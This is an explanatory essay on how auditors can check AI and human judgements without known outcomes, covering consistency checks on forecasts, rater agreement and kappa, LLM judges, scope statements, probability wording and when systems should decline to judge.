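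Many guidelines signal the strength of a recommendation in their wording. In *Clinical practice guideline on the use of single-operator cholangioscopy*, for example, the panel "recommends" a treatment if the recommendation is strong and "suggests" it if conditional. If an assistant reports that this panel "recommends" a procedure that it only "suggests", a reviewer can confirm the error by comparing the two words. An assistant may also quote the wording correctly and then tell a patient to have the meniscus operation without asking how much sport matters to him. The citations would all be accurate, but the advice would go further than the guideline.

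The strength of a recommendation also affects how an auditor should judge doctors. *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* says that adherence to a strong recommendation could be used to measure quality, and that a clinician who departs from one should record why. The same measure would be wrong for a conditional recommendation. If 45% of patients have good reason to refuse the operation, a surgeon who operates on every patient is probably ignoring those reasons.

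## Consistency of the system and agreement among reviewers

Many judgements have no guideline, answer key or outcome to check them against. An auditor can still compare a system's answers with one another, or ask several people to mark the same answer. Comparing the answers can prove that the system made a mistake, and comparing the reviewers' marks shows whether they apply a standard in the same way. Neither check shows that an answer is right, because a system can be consistently wrong and reviewers can all approve a bad answer.

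### A pair of bets that always loses

Suppose a model forecasts a 60% chance that a company will miss its bond payment. In a separate conversation, it forecasts a 55% chance that the company will pay on time. An investor who trusts both figures would pay 0.60 euros for a ticket worth 1 euro if the company misses the payment, and 0.55 euros for a ticket worth 1 euro if it pays on time. Together the tickets cost 1.15 euros, and exactly one will pay out, so the investor loses 0.15 euros whatever the company does.

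A reviewer can tell before the payment date that at least one of these forecasts is wrong. The 60% chance of a missed payment and the 55% chance that the payment is made add up to 115%, so the errors must total at least 15 percentage points. The check doesn't show how much of the error is in each forecast. If the true chance of a missed payment is 60%, the 55% should have been 40%, but if the true chance is 45%, the 55% was right and the 60% was too high.

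*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. The auditor looks for questions whose true answers must follow some rule, asks them separately, and checks whether the system's answers follow it. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage.

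The first test of the method used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human and scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Yet doing so changed Leela's score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chances fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. Random sampling can easily miss such failures. For the strongest version tested, a search algorithm designed to find them found up to nine times as many.

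The language models of 2023 failed much more often. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo's did so in 52.6%. Randomness explained only a small part of the inconsistency. When the researchers repeated questions word for word, they found less than a fifth as many large discrepancies as when they reworded them.

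They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then about invented versions of the same people with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record.

The bail test is especially useful for evaluative outputs because reviewers can apply it without agreeing on who deserves bail. They do have to agree that a worse record should never improve a defendant's chances. That rule is itself part of a standard, but few judges would dispute it. A lender could similarly require that a higher income, with everything else equal, never turns an approval into a refusal. If a system refuses the applicant with the higher income and approves the other, at least one of the two decisions is wrong by the lender's own standard.

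### Harder checks for newer models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten consistency checks and measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving two rival parties chances of winning that add up to 110%. When forecasting both an event and its opposite, OpenAI's o1-mini, then a leading reasoning model, failed on 58% of pairs in one set of questions and 52% in another.

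Auditors can run these checks immediately, but they can't compute Brier scores until the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues therefore asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. Across the models they tested, the correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The best single check, with a correlation of up to 0.92, was whether the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A equals the chance of both. The event-and-opposite check did much worse. On questions from news articles its correlation was −0.36, meaning that the more consistent models tended to be slightly less accurate.

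These correlations don't show that consistency makes forecasts accurate, since a stronger model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve.

Many newer models pass the simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent results for most models on two of them. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven current models a harder one, where they had to infer something that nobody had told them. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and puts the chance that the source is careful at 70%. It gives the source's latest report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless. The chance that the report is true must then be

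0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%

If the model answers 60% when asked directly, its judgements conflict. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from such calculations by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. The gaps for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were much larger.

Potash asked some questions in three wordings to find out whether a conflict persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's conflicts mostly depended on the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce its gap. Many of Gemini's conflicts persisted across wordings, and asking again would not remove them.

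Within every model, larger gaps accompanied larger errors (correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. An auditor can still use the gaps to decide which answers to check first. A small gap is less informative, because GPT-6.1 Sol, the most consistent model, was on average about four times as far from the truth as from its own calculations.

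### Consistent and still wrong

Suppose a system forecasts a 60% chance that a borrower will miss a payment and a 55% chance that the borrower won't. An auditor could make these forecasts consistent by lowering each by 7.5 percentage points, to 52.5% and 47.5%. If the true chance of a missed payment was 60%, this makes a correct forecast wrong, although the total squared error falls from 0.0225 to 0.01125. Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set never increases their total squared error, but it can worsen a forecast that somebody relies on.

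In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of correcting forecasts by GPT-5.1 and found that the most consistent forecasts were not the most accurate. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%. A language model with no special training for the task also removed every measured violation, but it made the Brier score 4% worse. The most accurate method used a small model, trained on past outcomes, that read the reasoning behind each forecast. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% but left between 10% and 18% of the inconsistency.

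A system can even pass consistency tests while ignoring the case. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a system that chooses among three labels and always assigns each one a 1/3 probability of being right and a 2/3 probability of being wrong. It satisfies every rule in the paper's tests but reveals nothing about the item. A scorecard can also be consistently unfair. If it adds ten points of risk to everyone from a certain district, rerunning it or rewording the application will produce the same unfair result.

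### Repeated runs and changes of wording

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called *temperature*, and a temperature of zero reduces it as far as the setting allows. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 500 questions based on real disputes. Even at a temperature of zero, the models sometimes changed their answer about which party should win when asked the same question again. A tenant who asks once and is told she has a strong case cannot tell whether a second try would have favoured her landlord.

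Other tasks are much more stable. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model forecast how optimistic finance chiefs would be in 6,075 survey responses, running each forecast three times. Random differences between runs accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in the averaged forecasts. An auditor therefore has to measure stability separately for each kind of question.

A change of wording is harder to interpret because the rewritten case may accidentally contain different medical information. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) therefore repeated its analysis on only the cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewrite. The physicians' accuracy on these cases changed by 0.8 percentage points on average. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B, a fairly small model, fell by 12.5 points on whether the patient should see a clinician and by 19.5 on whether to order a test or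 referral. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) likewise found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when the patient's gender or the writing style changed.

A result of "no change" may come from a software fault. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe making this mistake. They altered the format of the questions in two tests, but the program that scored the models built its prompts separately and never used the altered versions. The models looked perfectly stable because they received the same text twice. An auditor should save the exact text that reaches the system and confirm that it differs between the original and altered versions.

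If a bank's assistant recommends approving a loan application on one run and refusing it on the next, and the bank's policy allows only one result, one recommendation must be wrong. In a borderline case, the policy may allow both, but then the applicant's loan depends on luck. Two doctors might disagree without either being at fault, as Kölbel argues, but that doesn't justify inconsistency in a single system that is supposed to apply a single standard.

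### Agreement beyond chance

When checks of a system can't show whether its answers are right, organisations often ask experts to mark them. For example, two physicians might each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as pass or fail.

| | Second physician passes | Second physician fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician passes | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| First physician fails | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

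The two reviewers agree on 80 of the 100 answers, but they would be expected to agree on 74.5% by chance. Each passes 85 answers, so if they marked at random at that rate, both would pass an answer with a probability of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and both would fail it with a probability of 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, which adds up to 0.745.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieve:

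κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value is so low because, as the table shows, the second physician failed only 5 of the 15 answers that the first failed. The two therefore disagree most about the answers that matter most for safety.

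Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. If each physician had passed 50 answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. An auditor should therefore ask for the full table. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly argues that statistics that appear to describe an AI reviewer's reliability can instead describe the set of answers it marked.

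*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' marks from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. Each mark records whether one answer met one criterion, and usually two physicians marked each case. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the marks were passes, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. This figure is approximate because it pools 34 criteria and some cases had more than two markers.

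Physicians also disagree when diagnosing patients. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of a psychiatric manual in which kappa for major depression was 0.28. HealthBench's figures are therefore not evidence of careless marking. But if physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, a small difference between two chatbots' scores may depend on who marked the answers.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

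Reviewers can also agree because the same irrelevant fact influences them all. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in experiments published in 1988. In one, participants read about a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that the man died.

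The doctor had the same information in both versions. Without the operation, the man could expect ten more years of life. With it, he could expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, and less pain. Yet participants showed *outcome bias*, rating the decision more highly when he survived. In other experiments, they also rated decision makers as more competent after a good result. Participants who were asked said that the outcome should not affect their ratings, even though it did.

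When a reviewer doesn't know what the doctor knew, a bad outcome can be evidence that the doctor overlooked something. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by giving participants all the relevant information. An auditor reviewing an assistant's advice to operate should therefore not tell reviewers what happened to the patient. Testing whether the 8% was calibrated is a separate check, which does need outcomes.

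### The intelligence community's standards

American intelligence agencies have an unusually detailed standard for judging reasoning apart from results. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and a mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes in October 2002 led to reforms, including Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, first issued it in 2007. In the 2015 version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources. It must also follow nine "tradecraft" standards:

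1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain uncertainty.
3. Distinguish information from assumptions and judgements.
4. Analyse alternative explanations.
5. Address what matters to the reader, including the implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how the judgement differs from earlier ones, or why it stays the same.
8. Make accurate judgements.
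9. Use visual material where it helps.

A reviewer can apply most of these standards on the day a report appears. For example, a reviewer can check whether analysts considered that a country might be bluffing about its weapons, without knowing whether it has any. Even the eighth standard requires only the most accurate judgement possible with the available information. Under that standard, analysts also should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. An analyst who predicts an attack for good reasons can therefore meet the standards even if the attack never comes.

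*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that reviewers can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. In the paper's two experiments, people could apply the standards with only limited reliability. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, then had 15 raters assess 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual ratings had poor reliability despite training, but averages across raters had good to excellent reliability. The researchers recommended at least three raters for each report.

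A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of three has a reliability of

3 × 0.4 / (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.67

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, and it does not measure whether highly rated reports turn out to be correct. The agencies would have to compare the ratings with later events to find that out.

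The National Intelligence University (2024) reports that some critics find the standards too elementary, but that supporters and many critics agree they improve on what came before. It calls them a "necessary, if insufficient, condition" for good analysis. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's watchdog, found that new analysts at several military intelligence organisations had received no training in the standards during the pandemic, which increased the risk of inconsistent use. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, noted that the scoring scale did not appear to be public, so outsiders could read the standards but not check how reviewers used them to score reports.

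### AI models as reviewers

Hiring three experts for every answer is expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as reviewers. HealthBench's AI reviewer, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. This makes GPT-4.1 a reasonable substitute for one physician, but doesn't show that its marks are right. For example, it could give long answers higher marks than they deserve and still agree with physicians as well on average.

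AI reviewers often give nearly the same judgement each time, which can make them look more reliable than they are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied 12 models that marked essays. Most gave highly reliable scores on a single run, but each had its own bias towards strictness or leniency. Repeating the runs made the estimates more precise but couldn't correct this bias. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), a DeepSeek model was the most stable of three, but a GPT model's scores were closest to the official marks.

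*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings of research papers with the real decisions to accept or reject them. With a fixed pass mark, agreement was barely above chance (kappa of about 0.05). Averaging up to five runs left kappa about the same, because it reduced the random variation in the scores but not their systematic error.

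Using several different models helps if their errors differ. For example, a strict essay marker and a lenient one partly cancel each other out. But models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three wrong answers to choose from. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

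*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested AI reviewers partly on HealthBench. Its subtitle describes specialised decision models as cheaper and faster than language models but "wrong in the same places". In CliniCARE-Bench, most systems likewise gave a definite answer about the patient with cirrhosis when the file didn't support one.

Suppose three AI reviewers each mark 20% of answers wrongly. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8% of answers and all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2%, so about 1.5% of their unanimous marks are wrong. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's errors come from answers that fool all three, such as fluent advice with a misquoted guideline. Each reviewer still marks 20% of answers wrongly, but about 14% of their unanimous marks are now wrong.

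An auditor can look for shared errors by planting known mistakes. If 50 answers contain a misquoted guideline and all three AI reviewers pass 30 of them, the reviewers' agreement on other answers that involve guidelines is weak evidence that those answers are correct. Asking a pharmacist would probably help more than adding a fourth model.

### Noise or a contested standard?

People who review judgements disagree about what to do when reviewers differ. One approach treats disagreement as error. Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call unwanted variation between professional judgements *noise* and divide it into three kinds. Some reviewers are generally stricter than others, some react differently to particular cases, and the same reviewer may judge differently on another day. If these are all errors around one right answer, averaging the reviewers' judgements is the obvious remedy.

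Other researchers think that averaging can destroy information. Borgohain and Mariathas draw on work by Aroyo and Welty, who reject the assumption that every item has a single true label. Disagreement may also come from an ambiguous item, vague instructions or real differences between reviewers. An average then hides that reviewers were answering different questions or applying different standards.

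In the HealthBench data, differences in how strict physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. This remainder includes both lasting and momentary differences of opinion, so it can't show which of the two accounts for more of the disagreement.

When a question lacked important context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty, but uncertainty in the medicine itself left the odds practically unchanged. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that supplying the missing information could reduce disagreement, though this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

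An auditor can test whether reviewers disagree because their marks are noisy or because they use different criteria. Suppose six of ten physicians pass an answer that recommends surgery for a torn meniscus, and four fail it. The auditor asks them to mark it again a month later, without their earlier notes. If many change their marks, much of the disagreement was noise, and averaging more marks will help. If the same four fail it again because it does not take into account whether the patient plays sport, they are applying a criterion that the other six are not.

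The hospital then has to decide whether that question is required and write the decision into the rubric. If all ten physicians fail the answer under the new rubric, the dispute was about the standard. Their agreement shows that the rubric is now clear, but the six who originally passed the answer may still think the new requirement is a mistake. Until the hospital decides, it should report the six-to-four split and the reasons for it. A score of 60% would wrongly suggest that the physicians had judged the answer by the same standard and found it mediocre.

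## Stated scope, uncertainty and refusal to judge

When a hospital reports that its physicians split six to four over an answer, it warns readers not to rely too heavily on that answer. AI outputs can also carry warnings, such as the meniscus advice that ended "though I cannot examine your knee". These *stated limits* describe which uses the system was tested for, how uncertain its figures are, or which cases it should not judge. An auditor can verify many of them because they are claims about tests, error rates and missing data.

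### From the test to the actual use

Suppose a vendor sells a bank a model "validated for consumer lending". The auditor can compare the vendor's test report with the bank's records on the five points that Reynolds (2026) recommends in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* for joining any two studies of an AI system.

| Point | Vendor's test | Bank's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | The model plus staff who may overrule it |
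| Population | Salaried customers of a savings bank | Online applicants, a third of them self-employed |
| Conditions | Income taken from payslips | Income typed in by the applicant |
| Outcome | Default within 12 months | Default over the five years of the loan |
| Period | Loans made from 2021 to 2023 | Applications made in 2026 |

Both columns describe consumer lending, so none of the five differences is visible from the vendor's phrase. Documents can establish each mismatch, but finding out whether it matters takes more evidence. Self-employed people may repay as reliably as the model predicts, and the bank could check this by running the model on its past loans to them.

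Reynolds calls the step from tested cases to untested ones a *projection*. *Projectibility* is whether the evidence supports that step, so it makes no sense to call a model or a test projectible without naming the new cases. Even two well-supported projections may not justify a third. In his example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that finds the texts itself. These results don't show that a law firm's reviewed memos are nearly always right, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations. Both figures could be true even if the application overlooked a decisive case in 20% of requests, leaving a fifth of the memos defective.

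Combining two studies can mislead even when both cover the same drafts, as in Reynolds's second example. There, systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and lawyers catch 90% of the defects. Suppose a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts in 100 and a low-scoring one produces 30. The lawyers catch 36 of the 40. They catch 29 of the low-scoring system's 30, which contain invented citations, but only 7 of the high-scoring system's 10, which leave out a case and look fine on the page. Applying the 90% rate to each system predicts that one defect will survive from the high-scoring system and three from the low-scoring one. Instead, three survive from the high-scoring system and one from the low-scoring one, so the system with the better score leaves more errors in the finished work. An auditor can discover this only if the study of the lawyers reports catch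 rates for each kind of defect.

Reynolds also constructs an audit, with invented results, of a research assistant for employment lawyers in Ontario. The firm tolerates substantive defects in at most 3% of memos after a lawyer's review. It approves a use if the upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is below 3% and every citation leads to a source. It rejects the use if the lower bound is above 3% or a citation without a source remains. It treats any other result as unresolved.

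| Type of request | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Dead citations after review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a termination clause enforceable? | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 0 | Supported |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 0 | Unresolved |
| How much notice is reasonable? | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 2 | Defeated |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | 3 | Defeated |

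Two defects in 200 is 1%, but the upper bound is 3.11%, so the firm needs more cases before it can approve that use. The table also shows why a scope statement should name the type of request. If nine in ten requests concerned termination clauses, the combined defect rate would be 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.35%. A single figure for "employment law" would look low even though the assistant fails on notice periods. If the firm later updates the model or the legal database, even the first row will no longer describe the system it is using.

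A precise scope statement achieves little if people use the system for other things. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting what share of real use falls inside the authorised domain. If the firm's logs show that 300 of 1,000 questions were about tenancy, which its test didn't cover, the test is evidence about at most 70% of use. How much AI helps can also vary greatly between tasks that seem similar. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex managerial task correctly. It also cites a review of documents on AI medical devices approved in the United States. Only 9.0% of the documents contained a forward-looking study of how the device performs after release, so for most devices they don't show whether the original test results still hold.

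### Labelling a figure as an estimate

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to mark uncertain AI outputs about people as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts" (*What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, 2023). The record should also identify the AI system and the origin of the data, and note if the data later turns out to be wrong. Someone harmed by an incorrect inference can ask the organisation to add information that counters it.

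The ICO also warns that when labels are subjective, such as whether a social media post is offensive, a system may score highly on a test and yet only reproduce the average opinion of the people who labelled the test data. It therefore wants records to show when an output isn't meant to reflect objective fact. This would apply to most evaluative outputs.

This guidance is still online, but it carries a notice that it is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. It isn't a statutory code. According to ICO's *About this guidance*, organisations face no penalty for ignoring its good-practice recommendations if they comply with the law in another way. The ICO generally writes "must" for legal duties and "should" for good practice, and the sentence about guesses uses "should". Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that regulations in force since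 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. The code is not expected to take effect until 2027. Mondaq expected separate guidance on automated decisions in summer 2026, but ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in preparation, gives winter 2026.

"Guess" is a fair description of a credit score, but the word doesn't distinguish good guesses from bad ones. A range is more informative, and an auditor can test it. Suppose a system forecasts, with 90% confidence, that a company will hold between 20 and 30 million euros in cash at the end of the year. Of 200 such ranges, about 180 should contain the actual figure. If only 140 do, the ranges are too narrow. The auditor should also check their width, because a range from zero to ten billion euros would almost certainly contain the actual figure but be too wide to use.

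If a bureau puts a borrower's risk of default at 10% to 18%, the auditor has to test the range on a group of borrowers, as with a single probability. It also helps to ask what the range covers, because many ranges reflect only the limited number of past borrowers and would not widen if another reasonable scorecard gave the same borrower 30%.

### How readers understand "likely"

Written advice often expresses uncertainty with words such as "likely". Official bodies have tried to standardise these words, but their definitions differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three definitions of "likely": 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% at NATO.

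Readers' interpretations of probability words differ far more than the official scales do. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, users' estimates for "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%. Professionals didn't agree much more closely. Ten of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and the lowest estimate was that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. One possible reason is that forecasters consider even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche high. If so, "likely" describes both how often something happens and how much it matters. A doctor who calls a dangerous complication "likely" may be using the word the same way, and a patient who takes it as a frequency would then misunderstand her.

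People can greatly overestimate the risk of a rare event when it is described in words. In the health studies that *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed, people took "rare" to mean a 10% chance on average. In European medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. A patient who takes "rare" to mean 10% would therefore overestimate the risk at least a hundredfold.

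Each reader may interpret a given phrase fairly consistently. For example, one person may always take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* says that several reviews found this consistency, although other studies dispute it. To see how people understand a particular phrase, an auditor can consult Kucharski's *CAPphrase*, a public dataset of the numbers that more than 5,000 quiz participants gave to 19 phrases.

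Language models also differ in how they interpret words for probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions, and interpretations of "possible" varied most. This matters when one model summarises another's writing, since a "possible" default could become a 20% risk in one summary and a 50% risk in another. To check an assistant, an auditor can ask it for both a word and a number in 100 cases. If it uses "likely" for anything from 40% to 95%, readers can't tell from the word which probability it means.

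The simplest remedy is to print the numerical range beside the word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this with 924 people, using the scale from the American intelligence directive. When the text included the range, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", readers' interpretations matched the intended meaning 66% of the time, compared with 32% when they saw no numbers. Putting the numbers behind a link or in a pop-up brought no comparable improvement. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also reports that giving people a conversion table reduced misunderstandings only slightly. So an auditor shouldn't accept a definition of "likely" on page 40 as proof that readers understood the word on page 1.

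### When the system should decline

Sometimes the file is too thin for any verdict. To assess a system that can decline such cases, an auditor needs two figures:

coverage = cases judged / all cases

selective risk = errors among the judged cases / cases judged

Suppose a system judges 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 10%. A new version declines to judge 200 of these cases and gets 40 of the remaining 800 wrong, so its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. The 200 declined cases contained the other 60 errors, an error rate of 30%. If the system had declined 200 cases at random, the remaining 800 would have contained 80 errors on average, which is still 10%. The fall to 5% shows that the new version can identify, to some extent, the cases it is likely to get wrong.

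A vendor who advertises only the 5% error rate leaves out the cost of the 200 cases the system declines. Suppose each error costs a lender 500 euros, each manual review costs 50, and staff get 20 of the 200 cases wrong. If the system judges every case, its errors cost 100 × 500 = 50,000 euros. If it declines the 200, the lender pays 40 × 500 for the system's errors, 200 × 50 for the reviews and 20 × 500 for the staff's errors, which comes to 40,000. If a manual review costs 150 euros, that total rises to 60,000, and the lender would save money by letting the system judge every case. Applicants may still prefer to have a person look at their files.

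Coverage can also differ between groups. If 150 of the 200 applicants the system declines to judge are recent immigrants with short credit histories, then recent immigrants are most of the people who wait for a decision or go without a loan. German law requires a credit bureau to disclose when it has too little information about someone, which protects people from a baseless score but doesn't get them the loan. An auditor should ask for both coverage and selective risk by group.

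An auditor can test whether a system declines to judge because information is missing. The auditor takes 100 complete files and makes a copy of each without a necessary fact, such as the applicant's income. If the system declines to judge 90 of the incomplete files and 5 of the complete ones, its refusals depend on the missing fact. Declining 90 of each would show only that it declines often, whether or not the fact is present.

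Language models have done badly on tests of whether they decline to answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions had no proper answer because they lacked necessary information, rested on a false premise or concerned something nobody knows. Some were maths and science problems from which the researchers had deleted essential details. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. A carefully written instruction to decline helped but didn't solve the problem.

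Most of the systems in CliniCARE-Bench failed to decline in the cirrhosis case. Newer models may do better, and one case isn't enough to estimate how often current systems make this mistake.

### Why a general disclaimer is not enough

The system could judge all 1,000 cases and attach a warning to the 200 difficult ones instead of declining them. Answers with the warning would then be wrong 30% of the time and those without it 5% of the time, so a user with limited time would know which to check. If the system attached the same warning to all 1,000 answers, the warning would indicate only the overall error rate of 10%. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" may inform a first-time user, but it doesn't help anyone tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

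Disclaimers can make people more careful without making them better at judging which answers to trust. A user who trusts every answer a little less will also reject some correct ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered difficult questions, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. A disclaimer was one of three measures meant to improve their use of the advice. The measures reduced overreliance on the model but generally did not help people to follow good advice and reject bad advice.

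The wording of an uncertainty statement also matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

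In *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks developers of generative AI to tell users how accurate a system is and what it is for, and suggests labels and confidence scores. A law firm that responded to the consultation worried that developers would put less work into accuracy if disclaimers were enough to satisfy the law. This is plausible, but it is an opinion about incentives, not a finding about users. The ICO says it received little evidence on whether the technical measures it had proposed work in practice. Disclaimers also don't always protect the company that writes them, and in one court case they failed to protect a rating agency.

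An organisation can test whether its AI assistant's warnings work on the people meant to heed them. Suppose a bank gives its clerks 100 recommendations from its assistant, 20 of them wrong, and the assistant attaches a specific warning, such as "no proof of income since March", to 15 of the wrong ones. If the clerks catch 12 of those 15 but only 1 of the 5 without a warning, the warnings probably work, though the bank should also count how many correct recommendations the clerks rejected. If they catch only 3 of the 15, the warnings are accurate but the clerks rarely act on them.

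## How courts, regulators and accountants review opinions

Someone harmed by an opinion will want to know whether it was acceptable, even if it came with carefully worded warnings. Courts, financial supervisors and accountants faced this question about human opinions long before AI systems produced any. They mostly examine the basis for an opinion and leave the opinion itself to whoever gave it.

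### True facts and harsh opinions

In February 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against a business owner who wanted to stop a credit bureau in the Creditreform group from holding an unfavourable assessment of his creditworthiness (VI ZR 120/10). According to Becker (2011), in *Zur Haftung für kreditbeeinträchtigende Bonitätsauskünfte*, he lost because the assessment was a subjective judgement based on checkable facts that the bureau had described correctly. Free speech generally protects such judgements, and the court also gave weight to the interests of other businesses that wanted the information.

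Austrian law similarly distinguishes facts the public can check from opinions someone forms by reasoning from those facts, according to a ruling in the legal database JUSLINE.

False factual claims about a firm's credit are especially harmful. According to lecture notes from Universität Greifswald, a mere rumour can shake people's belief that the firm can pay. Its business partners usually can't check the rumour, so they avoid the firm to be safe.

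Becker thinks that an assessment based on true facts can be unlawful in rare cases. It would have to depart blatantly from what others conclude on comparable facts, as abusive criticism does, and an improper motive could count against its author. This is his own view, not the court's ruling, but it suggests a practical test. If an auditor gives the same file to five bureaus, and four put the risk of default between 8% and 15% while the fifth puts it at 70%, the fifth should have to justify its estimate. An estimate of 20% would be strict but would not need the same justification.

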